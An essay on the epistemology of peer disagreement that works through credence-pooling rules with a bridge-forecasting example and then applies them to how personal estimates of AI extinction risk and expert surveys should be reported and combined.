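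Cohen tentatively suggests that Nora's credence of 0.35 might be reasonable too. She knows that she is generally rational, which gives her some reason to think that this credence is rational. She doesn't normally think about this, but the disagreement makes it relevant. To avoid justifying everything that a generally sensible person believes, Cohen distinguishes subtle mistakes from obvious ones. If van Inwagen's argument about free will contains an error that only David Lewis could find, van Inwagen's general rationality supported his belief until Lewis pointed out the error. General rationality doesn't support the belief of a man who dislikes blond people, sees one commit a crime and decides that they are all criminals. So Nora's general rationality might support her credence if an ambiguous table had misled her, but not if she simply disliked old bridges.

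The "almost" in the title of Cohen's paper comes from what Jennifer Lackey calls personal information. Nora can be surer that she herself isn't drunk, exhausted or joking than that Omar isn't. She may therefore give her own opinion slightly more weight than his, and much more if his opinion seems crazy, as when a friend says that her share of the bill is $450. Kelly would let her dismiss that answer because of the figures on the bill, while Cohen would have her dismiss it because something is probably wrong with her friend. Omar's 0.1 is no sign that anything is wrong with him, so on Cohen's view she should end up only a little above 0.35.

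## How much weight does one's own impression deserve as evidence?

Suppose a county official has both forecasts, Nora's 0.6 and Omar's 0.1, but hasn't opened the file. She will look up how good each engineer's past forecasts were and combine the numbers accordingly. On Cohen's view, Nora should do almost the same, giving her own forecast slightly more weight because she knows she is sober and sincere. If an independent impression is one more piece of evidence, Nora should give her 0.6 about as much weight as the official does.

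### Treating yourself as a thermometer

White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether you should think of your own judgments as a third party would. You treat other people as thermometers when you use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, as Kelly's two friends use their instruments. If you must treat yourself this way too, it seems that you can't reasonably trust your own conviction over someone else's unless you already had reason to think you were more likely to be right. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

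Enoch (2010), in *Not just a truthometer*, argues that people can't treat themselves as truthometers and shouldn't try. A truthometer is a device that has a certain probability of tracking the truth. Nora can treat Omar as one, because she can look up how often bridges close after he says 0.1 and draw her own conclusion. If she treats her own 0.6 as a reading too, she still has to judge what it indicates. If she then treats that judgment as a reading, she needs another judgment to interpret it, so at some point she has to make a judgment that she doesn't treat as a reading.

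Enoch's point also affects how far Nora should trust Omar. Part of her evidence about his reliability is his record, which she can only judge as she sees it. If she thinks the file makes closure likely, his 0.1 looks like a mistake and counts a little against him. So unless she has a particular reason to doubt herself, she may trust herself somewhat more than him. But the mistake may be hers, in which case his record as she sees it is misleading.

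Enoch is right that Nora can't treat all her judgments as readings at once, but she can treat one of them that way. When she looks up past disputes like theirs in the county archive, she relies on her ability to read the archive, which Omar doesn't dispute. Similarly, someone who checks her watch against a station clock has to trust her eyes but not her watch. Enoch's objection has more force for a question like free will, where there is no archive and the judgments people would fall back on are also in dispute. He concludes that the right response to a peer depends on which background beliefs a person is justified in holding, so there is little general theory of peer disagreement to find.

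Schoenfield raises a different difficulty in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. She argues that the policy of treating our reasoning capacities like any other instrument doesn't fit with the idea that people can be rationally uncertain about what rationality requires. She proposes an alternative that keeps the policy but rules out that uncertainty. This would work for the official, who is unsure only about an ordinary factual question, how reliable the engineers are.

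### One voice in a hundred

If your impression is just one reading, it may seem to count for very little in a large group. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the problem of self-trust. Suppose you have 99 peers on some question. On the equal weight view, your own careful consideration seems to count for only a hundredth of the total, so you might as well take a poll instead of thinking the question through.

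Elga accepts most of this. If you get one answer to an arithmetic problem and 99 people who are equally good at arithmetic get another, you should become extremely confident that they are right. The same holds for any question that 99 genuine peers have assessed independently.

However, the figure of one hundredth comes from averaging, and Elga doesn't equate equal weight with averaging. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely initially, everyone is right 60 per cent of the time, and all the errors are independent. Each person's answer then multiplies the odds on it by 1.5. If 98 peers split evenly, their answers cancel out and yours still raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, so you should be 60 per cent confident in it, as you would be alone. Averaging all 99 credences would give only 50.1 per cent.

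If all 99 peers disagree with you, your answer still changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. But the final odds against you are 1.5⁹⁸ to 1, more than a hundred million billion to one, so your answer doesn't affect which side you should take. The odds are this extreme because the example assumes that people's errors are independent. In practice, the agreement of 99 moderately reliable people shouldn't make anyone that sure, since some of their errors will almost certainly have a common cause.

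Elga's other answer is that people have fewer peers than they think. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it and doesn't count her as a peer. The people Ann does count as peers on such questions tend to agree with her.

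One could object that Ann is taking her own side on the related questions for granted, and that she should instead treat the whole cluster as one disputed issue and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that she would then have no determinate opinion of Beth. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez if you set aside what the tabloids report, but not if you set aside the fact that the Earth exists. He concludes that the equal weight view implies nothing about how confident Ann should be in the larger dispute, and so doesn't require her to suspend judgment. But that doesn't entitle her to stay confident either. For that she needs something more, such as Christensen's default entitlement to trust one's own thinking.

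If Ann's allies agree with her about abortion because they share her political outlook, their agreement supports her view much less than agreement from people who reached the same view independently. Elga mentions in a note that a full account would have to consider how independently peers reached their conclusions, but he leaves this out for simplicity.

The same problem arises with your own past opinions. Elga thinks you should defer to an old conclusion in proportion to how likely you would have thought it, setting aside both your old and your new reasoning, that your earlier self would be the one who was right. If Nora finds a forecast she wrote for the same bridge last year, she should usually treat her earlier self as nearly a peer. She should discount the forecast heavily if she has since found a clear mistake in it or changed her whole approach to old bridges. If the old forecast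 agrees with the new one, she learns less than she would from Omar's agreement, because she probably brought the same habits to both.

### Two engineers, two files

So far Nora and Omar have read the same file. Suppose instead that the county splits it, giving Nora the load tests and Omar an underwater survey of the foundations, and that they again arrive at 0.6 and 0.1. Barnett points out that all sides in the disagreement debate agree you should take account of people who have evidence you lack. They can still disagree about how. A pooling rule is a formula for combining several people's credences into one, and three common rules give very different answers here. The rules that use odds convert the combined odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

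| Pooling rule | Calculation | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | √(1.5 × 0.111) ≈ 0.408 | 0.29 |
| Multiplying the odds | 1.5 × 0.111 ≈ 0.167 | 0.14 |

The plain average is right when you should use only one of the two numbers but have no idea which. Suppose the county mixed up its papers and one of the engineers read about a different bridge. If each engineer is equally likely to have read the wrong file, the probability of closure is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.35. The same reasoning applies if both read the same file but only one read it correctly.

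The geometric mean suits two people who have the same evidence and have each misjudged its strength by some unpredictable factor. It is the square root of the product of their odds (the cube root for three people, and so on). Suppose Nora and Omar both read a new report that triples the odds of closure. Each triples their own odds, so the geometric mean also triples and the report counts once. Multiplying their odds together would count it twice, raising the result by a factor of nine.

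Multiplying the odds is right when each person has separate evidence and both initially thought closure as likely as not. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend this rule, which they call Upco, in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They show that it gives the same answer as conditionalisation under a simple assumption about how a peer's reports relate to the truth. Here, the probability that Omar reports a given credence must be proportional to that credence if the bridge will close, and to one minus that credence if it will stay open. His report of 0.1 is then nine times as probable if the bridge will stay open, so Nora divides her odds of closure by nine.

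"Updating on the Credences of Others" offers Upco as a shortcut and still treats conditionalisation as the ideal. But to conditionalise, you would need an opinion in advance about every credence your peers might report. With just two claims and two peers who report in tenths, you would have to spread your credence over more than 300,000 possibilities.

Upco treats both people alike, since swapping their credences doesn't change the result, but it doesn't give an impression a fixed share of that result. Someone with a credence of 0.4 moves to 0.86 if her peer's credence is 0.9, but stays at 0.4 if it is 0.5. The result can also lie outside the range of the two credences, as Christensen thinks it sometimes should. If one doctor is 0.97 confident in a dosage and a colleague who worked it out separately is 0.96 confident, Upco takes both of them to about 0.999. Easwaran and colleagues call this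 synergy, and they consider it a fault of averaging that it never allows synergy.

They think philosophers have equated equal weight with averaging partly because so many of their examples are symmetrical. If one peer has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2, both rules give 0.5.

Easwaran and colleagues also object that averaging can create a connection between events that neither person believed in, but this is less clearly a fault. Suppose one person gives each of two coins a one-third chance of landing heads, another gives each a two-thirds chance, and both think that one toss tells you nothing about the other. If you average their credences in the four possible outcomes and then see the first coin land heads, your credence in heads on the second toss rises from 1/2 to 5/9. If one of these people is right and you don't know which, 5/9 is the credence you should have, because heads on the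 first toss is evidence for the two-thirds estimate.

### Subtracting what they share

The 0.14 rests on the assumption that 0.5 is the neutral starting point. But about one in five of the county's old bridges closes within ten years, and both engineers knew this before they opened their files. Each number already includes that background rate, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. To count it once, Nora has to divide by the odds that she and Omar would both have given on what they share:

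combined odds = Nora's odds × Omar's odds ÷ shared odds

1.5 × 0.111 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 0.667

That is a credence of 0.4, which is higher than the plain average. The same two forecasts can support almost anything, depending on where the engineers started:

| Shared starting credence | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 |

If both started from 0.1, Omar's survey did not change his forecast. His forecast then gives Nora no new evidence, and she should stay at 0.6. If both started from 0.05, the survey roughly doubled his odds. Hearing "0.1" from him should then make her *more* confident that the bridge will close, although his number is far below hers.

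The same reasoning applies when the engineers agree. If both started from 0.2 and both said 0.6 after reading different files, each file multiplied the odds by six. Together the files take the odds from 0.25 to 9, so Nora should be 90 per cent confident. If they had read the same file, Omar's 0.6 would mostly be evidence that she had read it correctly, and she should stay near 0.6.

Easwaran and colleagues describe their basic rule as one for peers with completely independent evidence, and they allow for other starting points and for shared background knowledge. They show why the starting point matters with an example about Bob's birthday. You have no idea when it is, so you give each day a probability of about 1/365. Alice says it is either 8 or 9 April and gives each day 0.5. If you ask only whether it is 8 April and treat 0.5 as neutral, her answer doesn't change your probability. They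 solve this by applying the rule to all 365 days at once. Dividing the combined odds by the shared starting odds of 1 to 364 also gives 0.5.

Subtraction doesn't solve Nora's original problem. Two people who share the whole file and read it perfectly give the same number, which is also their shared starting point. If their numbers differ, at least one of them has misread the file, so formulas that assume correct reading don't apply. Nora then needs to know how often engineers misread files, which is why the archive was useful.

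It isn't always clear which of these situations people are in. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that anyone can say precisely what it means for peers to have the same evidence. They imagine two people who can tell male chicks from female ones at a glance but can't explain how. Looking at the same chick, one is 0.7 confident that it is male and the other 0.9, but they may be responding to different features. Nora and Omar could also notice different things in the same photograph. The more their attention differs, the more their estimates resemble those of people who have read different files.

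Later work has strengthened the case for multiplying, at least where evidence is separate. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss Franz Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider what happens when your new opinion also affects your other beliefs. If Nora becomes more confident that the bridge will close, she should also become more confident that the county will have to divert a bus route. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that if she uses Upco in such cases, the order in which she consults her peers doesn't matter.

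The result of plain averaging depends on the order in which one meets peers, even for a single question. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone at 0.3 who meets one peer at 0.5 and another at 0.8. Averaging each time, she ends at 0.6 if she meets the 0.5 peer first and at 0.525 if she meets the other first. Upco gives about 0.63 either way. But this doesn't make Upco the right rule for people who share evidence, because it consistently counts the shared evidence too often.

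### Should a novice count her own impression at all?

Ruth, a county councillor with no training in engineering, looks at the photographs in the file and thinks the rust looks terrible. Nora then tells her it is harmless. On Huemer's view, Ruth should give her own impression very little weight. On a stricter view, called pre-emption, she should give it none.

Linda Zagzebski defends pre-emption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), adapting an idea of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces some of your own reasons for acting instead of being added to them. On Zagzebski's account, if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out yourself, that person's belief likewise replaces your own reasons on the question.

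The best argument for deferring to a more reliable judge is about track records. Suppose Ruth and Nora each judge whether cracks are dangerous, and half of the cracks are. Nora is right 90 per cent of the time and Ruth 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 42 cracks in every 100, and Nora will be right about 36 of those. Ruth will be right 90 per cent of the time if she always defers, but only 84 per cent if she overrules Nora in one disagreement in five, chosen at random. To gain by overruling Nora, she would need some sign that was more than six times as common in disagreements where she was right as in those where Nora was. A strong feeling of being right is unlikely to be that informative.

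Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a revised version of the pre-emption view, in which pre-emption is a case of defeat. On their view, learning what an authority believes defeats the support that the novice's own reasons would otherwise give her. Her reasons may be good, but she now has a much better source on the same question, like someone who has been guessing the time and then sees an accurate clock.

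Several critics think the novice should treat an expert's opinion as very strong evidence and add it to her own. Christoph Jäger questions why your own good reasons should drop out when an authority agrees with you. He thinks a good authority should help you understand the subject. Katherine Dormandy argues that you lose something of epistemic value if you have good reasons and don't base your belief on them. She thinks you can base a belief on both an authority's word and your own reasons.

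The track-record argument shows that Ruth should always pick Nora's answer, but the critics are right that it doesn't show she should always be equally confident in it. Suppose Nora says that a crack is harmless. On the figures for Ruth, the chance that it is dangerous is about 7 per cent if Ruth agrees and about 14 per cent if she disagrees. She should believe Nora in both cases, but if the county inspects every crack that has more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, her impression decides whether anyone inspects this one.

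A defender of pre-emption can reply that the errors probably aren't independent. Ruth may be right mainly about obvious cracks, which Nora gets right too. If, among the cracks Nora calls harmless, Ruth is no more likely to call a crack dangerous when it is than when it isn't, her opinion adds nothing to Nora's. Raz had a related worry about double counting, since an arbitrator's decision is already based on the reasons the two parties brought to her. In the same way, Nora's opinion already takes account of the photographs, so if Ruth adds them to it, she counts the rust twice. This is a good reason for Ruth to give her impression no weight in such cases. But it depends on what Ruth and Nora each notice, so it supports zero weight as a common result but not as a general rule.

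Jennifer Lackey raises a more serious objection to pre-emption. She argues that if an authority's belief replaces all of a novice's own reasons, the novice has no grounds for rejecting even an outrageous claim, such as a trusted religious leader's teaching that some people are inferior. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh, rather than as authorities.

Defenders of pre-emption can say that the outrageous remark shows that the speaker is not an authority. Elga makes a similar point about complete deference. He would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she were confident that it would rain aubergines, he would decide that she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you have identified one. But Elga can reject the aubergine forecast only because he has his own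 view about what falls from the sky. A novice's own reasons must therefore still count towards whether to trust the authority, even if they no longer count directly towards the answer, and this concedes much of what Lackey wants.

Complete deference also doesn't mean ignoring what you know. Elga distinguishes an "expert", whose credence you simply adopt, from a "guru", whose judgment you trust but who may lack information that you have. With a guru, you adopt the credence that she would have if she knew what you know. In his example, the forecaster gives rain a 5 per cent chance because she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should ask how likely she would think rain was if she knew. Suppose, similarly, that Ruth saw a lorry hit one of the girders last night and nobody has told Nora. Ruth can give her own judgment no weight and still take the collision into account,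 by adopting the credence that Nora would have if she knew about it.

### What an impression does at zero weight

If Ruth's judgment adds nothing to Nora's, Ruth can't use it as a check on Nora's errors. She would be no more likely to disagree when Nora is wrong than when Nora is right, so their disagreement would be no reason to suspect a mistake. If their disagreement is a reason to ask Nora to look again, it is also a reason to be slightly less confident in Nora's answer until she does, which means Ruth's impression deserves some weight.

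A defender of pre-emption could accept that the ideal weight is small but not zero, and still recommend zero because people overrate themselves. Ruth would then ask Nora about the rust, and believe Nora's original answer until Nora replied. This policy is sensible if Ruth would otherwise give her own impression too much weight. It fails if she concludes that asking is pointless.

An impression can help someone understand a claim even if it deserves no weight as evidence. Barnett's belief about trade deficits comes entirely from economists, but his own wrong impression shows him what he would have to learn to understand why they are right. Similarly, Ruth could have no doubt that the rust is harmless and still ask Nora why, when it looks so bad. If Nora explains that the stains come from a drainpipe rather than the girders, Ruth's impression will change, although her credence may hardly move.

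Someone who defers can still have an irrational impression, as Sage did after taking the drug. Barnett applies this to Elga's problem of self-trust. If you are one of 100 experts and the other 99 independently conclude p, you should be confident of p whatever you make of the evidence yourself, but you are still rationally required to be inclined towards the view that the evidence best supports.

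## What should a personal AI risk number report?

Which number a listener needs depends on what other forecasts she will use. If Nora is the only engineer the county consults, the official should want Nora's 0.35, her best estimate after taking Omar's opinion into account. If the official already has Omar's 0.1 and means to combine the two forecasts, she should want Nora's 0.6, because using the 0.35 would count Omar's opinion twice.

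People who publish a personal estimate of the risk that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity, often called a p(doom), have two kinds of reader. One sees a single estimate in a headline and takes it as that expert's best guess. Another averages fifty estimates. Most people publish only one number and seldom mention how much of it comes from other people's numbers.

### One opinion counted twice

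In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett describes two equally reliable doctors, Ash and Violet, who see the same patient. Ash's diagnosis is p and Violet's is not-p. When they disagree, Ash always suspends judgment and Violet always keeps her original view. If the patient hears only their final opinions, that Ash is undecided and Violet believes not-p, she may conclude that not-p is the better guess, even though their original diagnoses were evenly split. She would be counting Violet's opinion twice, because it is also the reason Ash is undecided.

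Suppose Ash starts with a credence of 0.9 in p and Violet with 0.1. If Ash moves to 0.5 and Violet stays at 0.1, the average of their credences falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The new average gives Violet's starting credence three-quarters of the weight.

Barnett advises the patient to combine the doctors' inclinations, not their beliefs. This advice holds whichever view of peer disagreement is right, because the doctors have evidence that the patient lacks. He also warns that simply averaging the inclinations isn't enough, because the patient would need to know how reliable each doctor is and how correlated their errors tend to be.

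### Ten forecasters, one of them famous

The distortion can be much larger in a group. Suppose ten people have each thought about whether AI will cause human extinction this century. One of them is well known, and her impression is 50 per cent. The other nine each have an impression of 2 per cent. Each of the nine has heard only the well-known forecaster's opinion, regards her as a peer, and moves to the midpoint, 26 per cent. She hasn't heard from any of them and stays at 50. A journalist then asks all ten for their probability:

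mean of the reports: (50 + 9 × 26) / 10 = 28.4 per cent

mean of the impressions: (50 + 9 × 2) / 10 = 6.8 per cent

The well-known forecaster's impression makes up all of her own report and half of each of the others. That gives her 55 per cent of the weight in the journalist's average instead of 10 per cent, and leaves the others with 5 per cent each. This weighting would be right if the journalist had reason to trust her eleven times as much as any of the others, but she got it only because more people had heard of her. Using the median doesn't help, since the median report is 26 per cent and the median impression is 2 per cent. The reports also agree more closely than the impressions behind them. Nine of the ten forecasters give the same figure, which a reader could easily mistake for nine separate calculations with the same result.

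None of the nine has obviously done anything wrong. If all ten had heard each other's impressions and averaged them, they and the journalist would all have reported 6.8 per cent. The problem is that each of the nine deferred to the one person she could hear, and the journalist didn't know it.

An *information cascade* is a more extreme case, in which people go along with earlier opinions whatever their own evidence suggests. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question in turn, aloud, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. If the first two answer yes, the next person should also answer yes even if her own evidence points to no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. The first two will both be wrong one time in nine, and a thousand people may then agree on the wrong answer based on only two people's evidence.

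A probability preserves more information than a yes or no. A listener can work back from the 26 per cent to the 2 per cent the forecaster held before deferring, as Aaron could work back to Max's first forecast of rain, but only if she knows whom the forecaster deferred to and how much. She can't learn either from the 26 per cent alone.

Language models may be an extreme example of repeated opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question about the risk. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent judgments and may echo their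 training data, including published polls of experts. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. So someone who asks five chatbots and gets "about 10 per cent" from each has probably learned little more than from asking one.

### Reporting what the evidence did

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk propose a different remedy in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. They think people should report how much their evidence changed their odds, not their final credence.

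In their example, Jane and James both think there is an 80 per cent chance that a coin is fair. If it isn't fair, it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Each tosses it five times in private. Jane gets five heads and becomes 65 per cent confident that the coin is unfair. James gets four heads and a tail and ends at 39 per cent. Together they have nine heads in ten tosses, which should make them 83 per cent confident, whereas averaging their answers would give 52 per cent. They can reach 83 per cent without describing their tosses. Jane says that her results are about seven and a half times as likely if the coin is unfair, and James says that his are about two and a half times as likely. Multiplying these gives about nineteen, which turns their starting odds of 1 to 4 into nearly 5 to 1.

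An estimate of AI risk also combines a starting estimate with a response to evidence. Suppose two people both say 5 per cent. One started at 5 per cent and thinks the arguments for danger give no reason to change that. The other started at 0.1 per cent, because hardly any technology has ever threatened to kill everyone, and thinks the arguments multiply the odds by about fifty. Someone judging the arguments should draw opposite lessons from these two people, although their numbers are the same.

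Salamon and Rayhawk warn that people may multiply their ratios only if the ratios come from independent evidence. Jane and James each had their own five tosses, but people who think about AI risk have mostly read the same books and papers. Suppose ten people all start at 1 per cent, and each thinks that the same famous argument triples the odds. If they treat their ratios as independent, they will multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and become 99.8 per cent sure of extinction. If they count the argument once, they will be at about 3 per cent. Reporting the ratio is a good way to separate a starting point from the arguments, but a listener can't tell from the ratios alone how to combine them.

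### Saying whom you defer to

In October 2022, Sam Clarke applied the worry about double counting to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, he suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline had tried to form an independent impression. If people treat one another's forecasts as independent when they all stem from "the same (e.g.) ten people", the community will think it has far more evidence than it has. He suspected that people could also be clearer about whom they defer to on p(doom).

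Clarke proposes naming the source along with the number. One of his sample statements is from someone who put her own numbers into a published model after half an hour's thought and doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. Another is from someone who has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. These statements are much more useful than "median 2040" because a listener can tell whether she has already counted the same model.

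Clarke also linked to a survey on whom people defer to most about timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves or the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Forum users who had formed their own view may have been more willing to answer, so the result probably overstates how much independent thinking there was.

Some people still consider cascades when choosing which number to give. In the discussion under *Broad timelines*, a 2026 forum post, one commenter gives probabilities closer to a "non-deference view" to avoid feeding a cascade, and explains how the view after deference differs. The commenter adds that the two are hard to separate. That is probably true for most people who have followed the subject for years, for the same reason that Nora can't say how much of her opinion of old bridges came from a lecturer.

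### What the surveys collect

The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't specify which number respondents should give. AI Impacts, a research group, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* (2025). The 2023 version, which Kauk reused word for word, begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and goes on to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A respondent could read "you" as a request for her best estimate after considering everything, or for her own judgment, on the assumption that the researchers will combine it with other people's. AI Impacts is in the position of Barnett's patient, so the impression would be the more useful answer. Katja Grace, who helped revive the impression terminology in 2017, leads the survey.

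The results of the 2024 round came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10 per cent and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

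The median answer may have doubled because AI systems had improved or because the arguments had convinced respondents. Part of the rise may also have come from respondents hearing more people give high numbers, including in the survey's own earlier results. AI Impacts could have found out by asking for two numbers, one that took other people's estimates into account and one that didn't, or by asking how much of each answer came from those estimates.

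Wording also affects what people think their own view is. In the 2024 round, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are more likely to be in the sample. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. Asking for impressions would remove double counting but wouldn't solve these problems.

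The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members make specific predictions that the institute can later check. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes a question from late spring 2026 about the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Someone who expects the institute to score her predictions has reason to use everything she knows, including what other forecasters think. Her answers are therefore likely to be all-things-considered credences. This makes each answer a better forecast, but it also makes the panel's average harder to interpret.

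The institute also asked its panellists what share of them would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of the scenario. After a reader objected, it changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the scenario. The answers are neither impressions nor credences about AI. A panellist can't set other people's opinions aside when she answers, because the question is about those opinions.

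Some forecasters do publish two numbers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a mathematical model of when advanced AI will arrive. Its January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, gives the "all-things-considered" distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, separately from the model's raw outputs. This is better than a single date, but it doesn't show how much he defers to others. He could depart from the model because he thinks it leaves something out, or because other forecasters disagree with it. Someone combining his forecast with others would want his independent impression, which a commenter on Lewis's essay called a private signal, and the post doesn't give it.

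### Five meanings of 10 per cent

Individual estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post, in which he says that AI could kill all humans and adds, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

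Hubinger's wording leaves it unclear whether his number is an independent impression or his all-things-considered view. "Personally" could mean that he was leaving out other people's opinions, but it more probably means that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. He also used the word "believe", which suggests the all-things-considered view. Even then, it would matter how much that view rests on conversations with colleagues who also publish estimates.

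Around the same time, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 per cent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

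Readers can't meaningfully average these numbers, even if all of them are impressions, because Williams's 70 per cent is conditional on there being no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10 per cent, his unconditional estimate would be 40 per cent. A reader would need to know his figures for that chance and that reduced risk before comparing his estimate with Irving's.

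Time limits also get changed in reporting. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says researchers at Anthropic estimate the risk "this decade", although the article quotes Hubinger's phrase correctly. Shendruk quotes him, then writes of a 10 per cent chance by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, 10 per cent by 2036 would mean about 4 per cent by the end of 2030.

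People may also pick up a figure from one another. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, perhaps within a decade. But it quotes him as saying "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which sounds like a comment on a figure somebody had put to him. If so, anyone who counts Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates as separate is making the patient's mistake. NDTV also mentions a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts estimated a 10 per cent chance of a far less extreme event.

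| Whose figure | What it is the probability of | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (more than 10%) | human extinction | within ten years |
| Nanda (at least 10%) | human extinction | no date reported |
| AI researchers, median, in Portfolio | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date |
| Language models, median, in Kauk | the same | no date |
| MIT experts, in NDTV | over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | within five years |

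A reader who sees "10 per cent" in five articles may overestimate how well established the figure is. Only the researchers and the language models were answering the same question, and the models had probably learned from researchers' answers.

### Where the number gets its support

Under Christensen's independence principle, someone deciding how much confidence to place in her own estimate has to judge her reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Nora could do this by looking up 100 similar disagreements in the county archive. No such archive exists for civilisations that built powerful AI, so we can't check how often people who say "10 per cent" are right.

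Waiting won't help much in deciding between estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 1 per cent. Survival to 2036 has a probability of 0.90 on the first estimate and 0.99 on the second, so it would multiply the odds of the first against the second by only 0.91. Williams's estimate is easier to test. If three years pass with no regulation or slowdown, survival will shift the odds against his 70 per cent by a factor of more than three, relative to an estimate of 1 per cent.

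Forecasters have a short record on nearer questions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Someone could use this record to judge how far to trust her own view of the pace of progress. It is much less useful for judging whether people will lose control of the systems they build, which is the part of the question where estimates of extinction risk differ most.

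She also has the spread of other people's answers. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of its question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. So whichever side of 10 per cent the evidence supports, about half of these researchers are on the wrong side, and she has no track record to show that she isn't one of them. On Christensen's view, she is entitled by default to trust her own thinking, so she can still keep some of her own view. But an all-things-considered number that rests on this entitlement lacks the support that Nora's 0.35 gets from the outcomes of real bridges, and anyone who publishes such a number should say so.

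Her final number also depends heavily on whom she counts as a peer. If her impression is 2 per cent and she gives equal weight to Irving alone, she gets 26 per cent. If she instead gives equal weight to the median in the AI Impacts survey, she gets 6. As with Elga's Ann and Beth, people who worry about AI tend to treat those who share their other opinions about it as peers. Listeners can't correct for this unless they know whose views she weighed.

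On Kelly's total evidence view, by contrast, the right credence depends on the original evidence as well as on who believes what. If that is right, a number is only as good as the argument behind it, and the author has to publish the argument too. A listener who gets only the number can't assess the original evidence, like the two people who added up ten figures in their heads and then forgot the figures.

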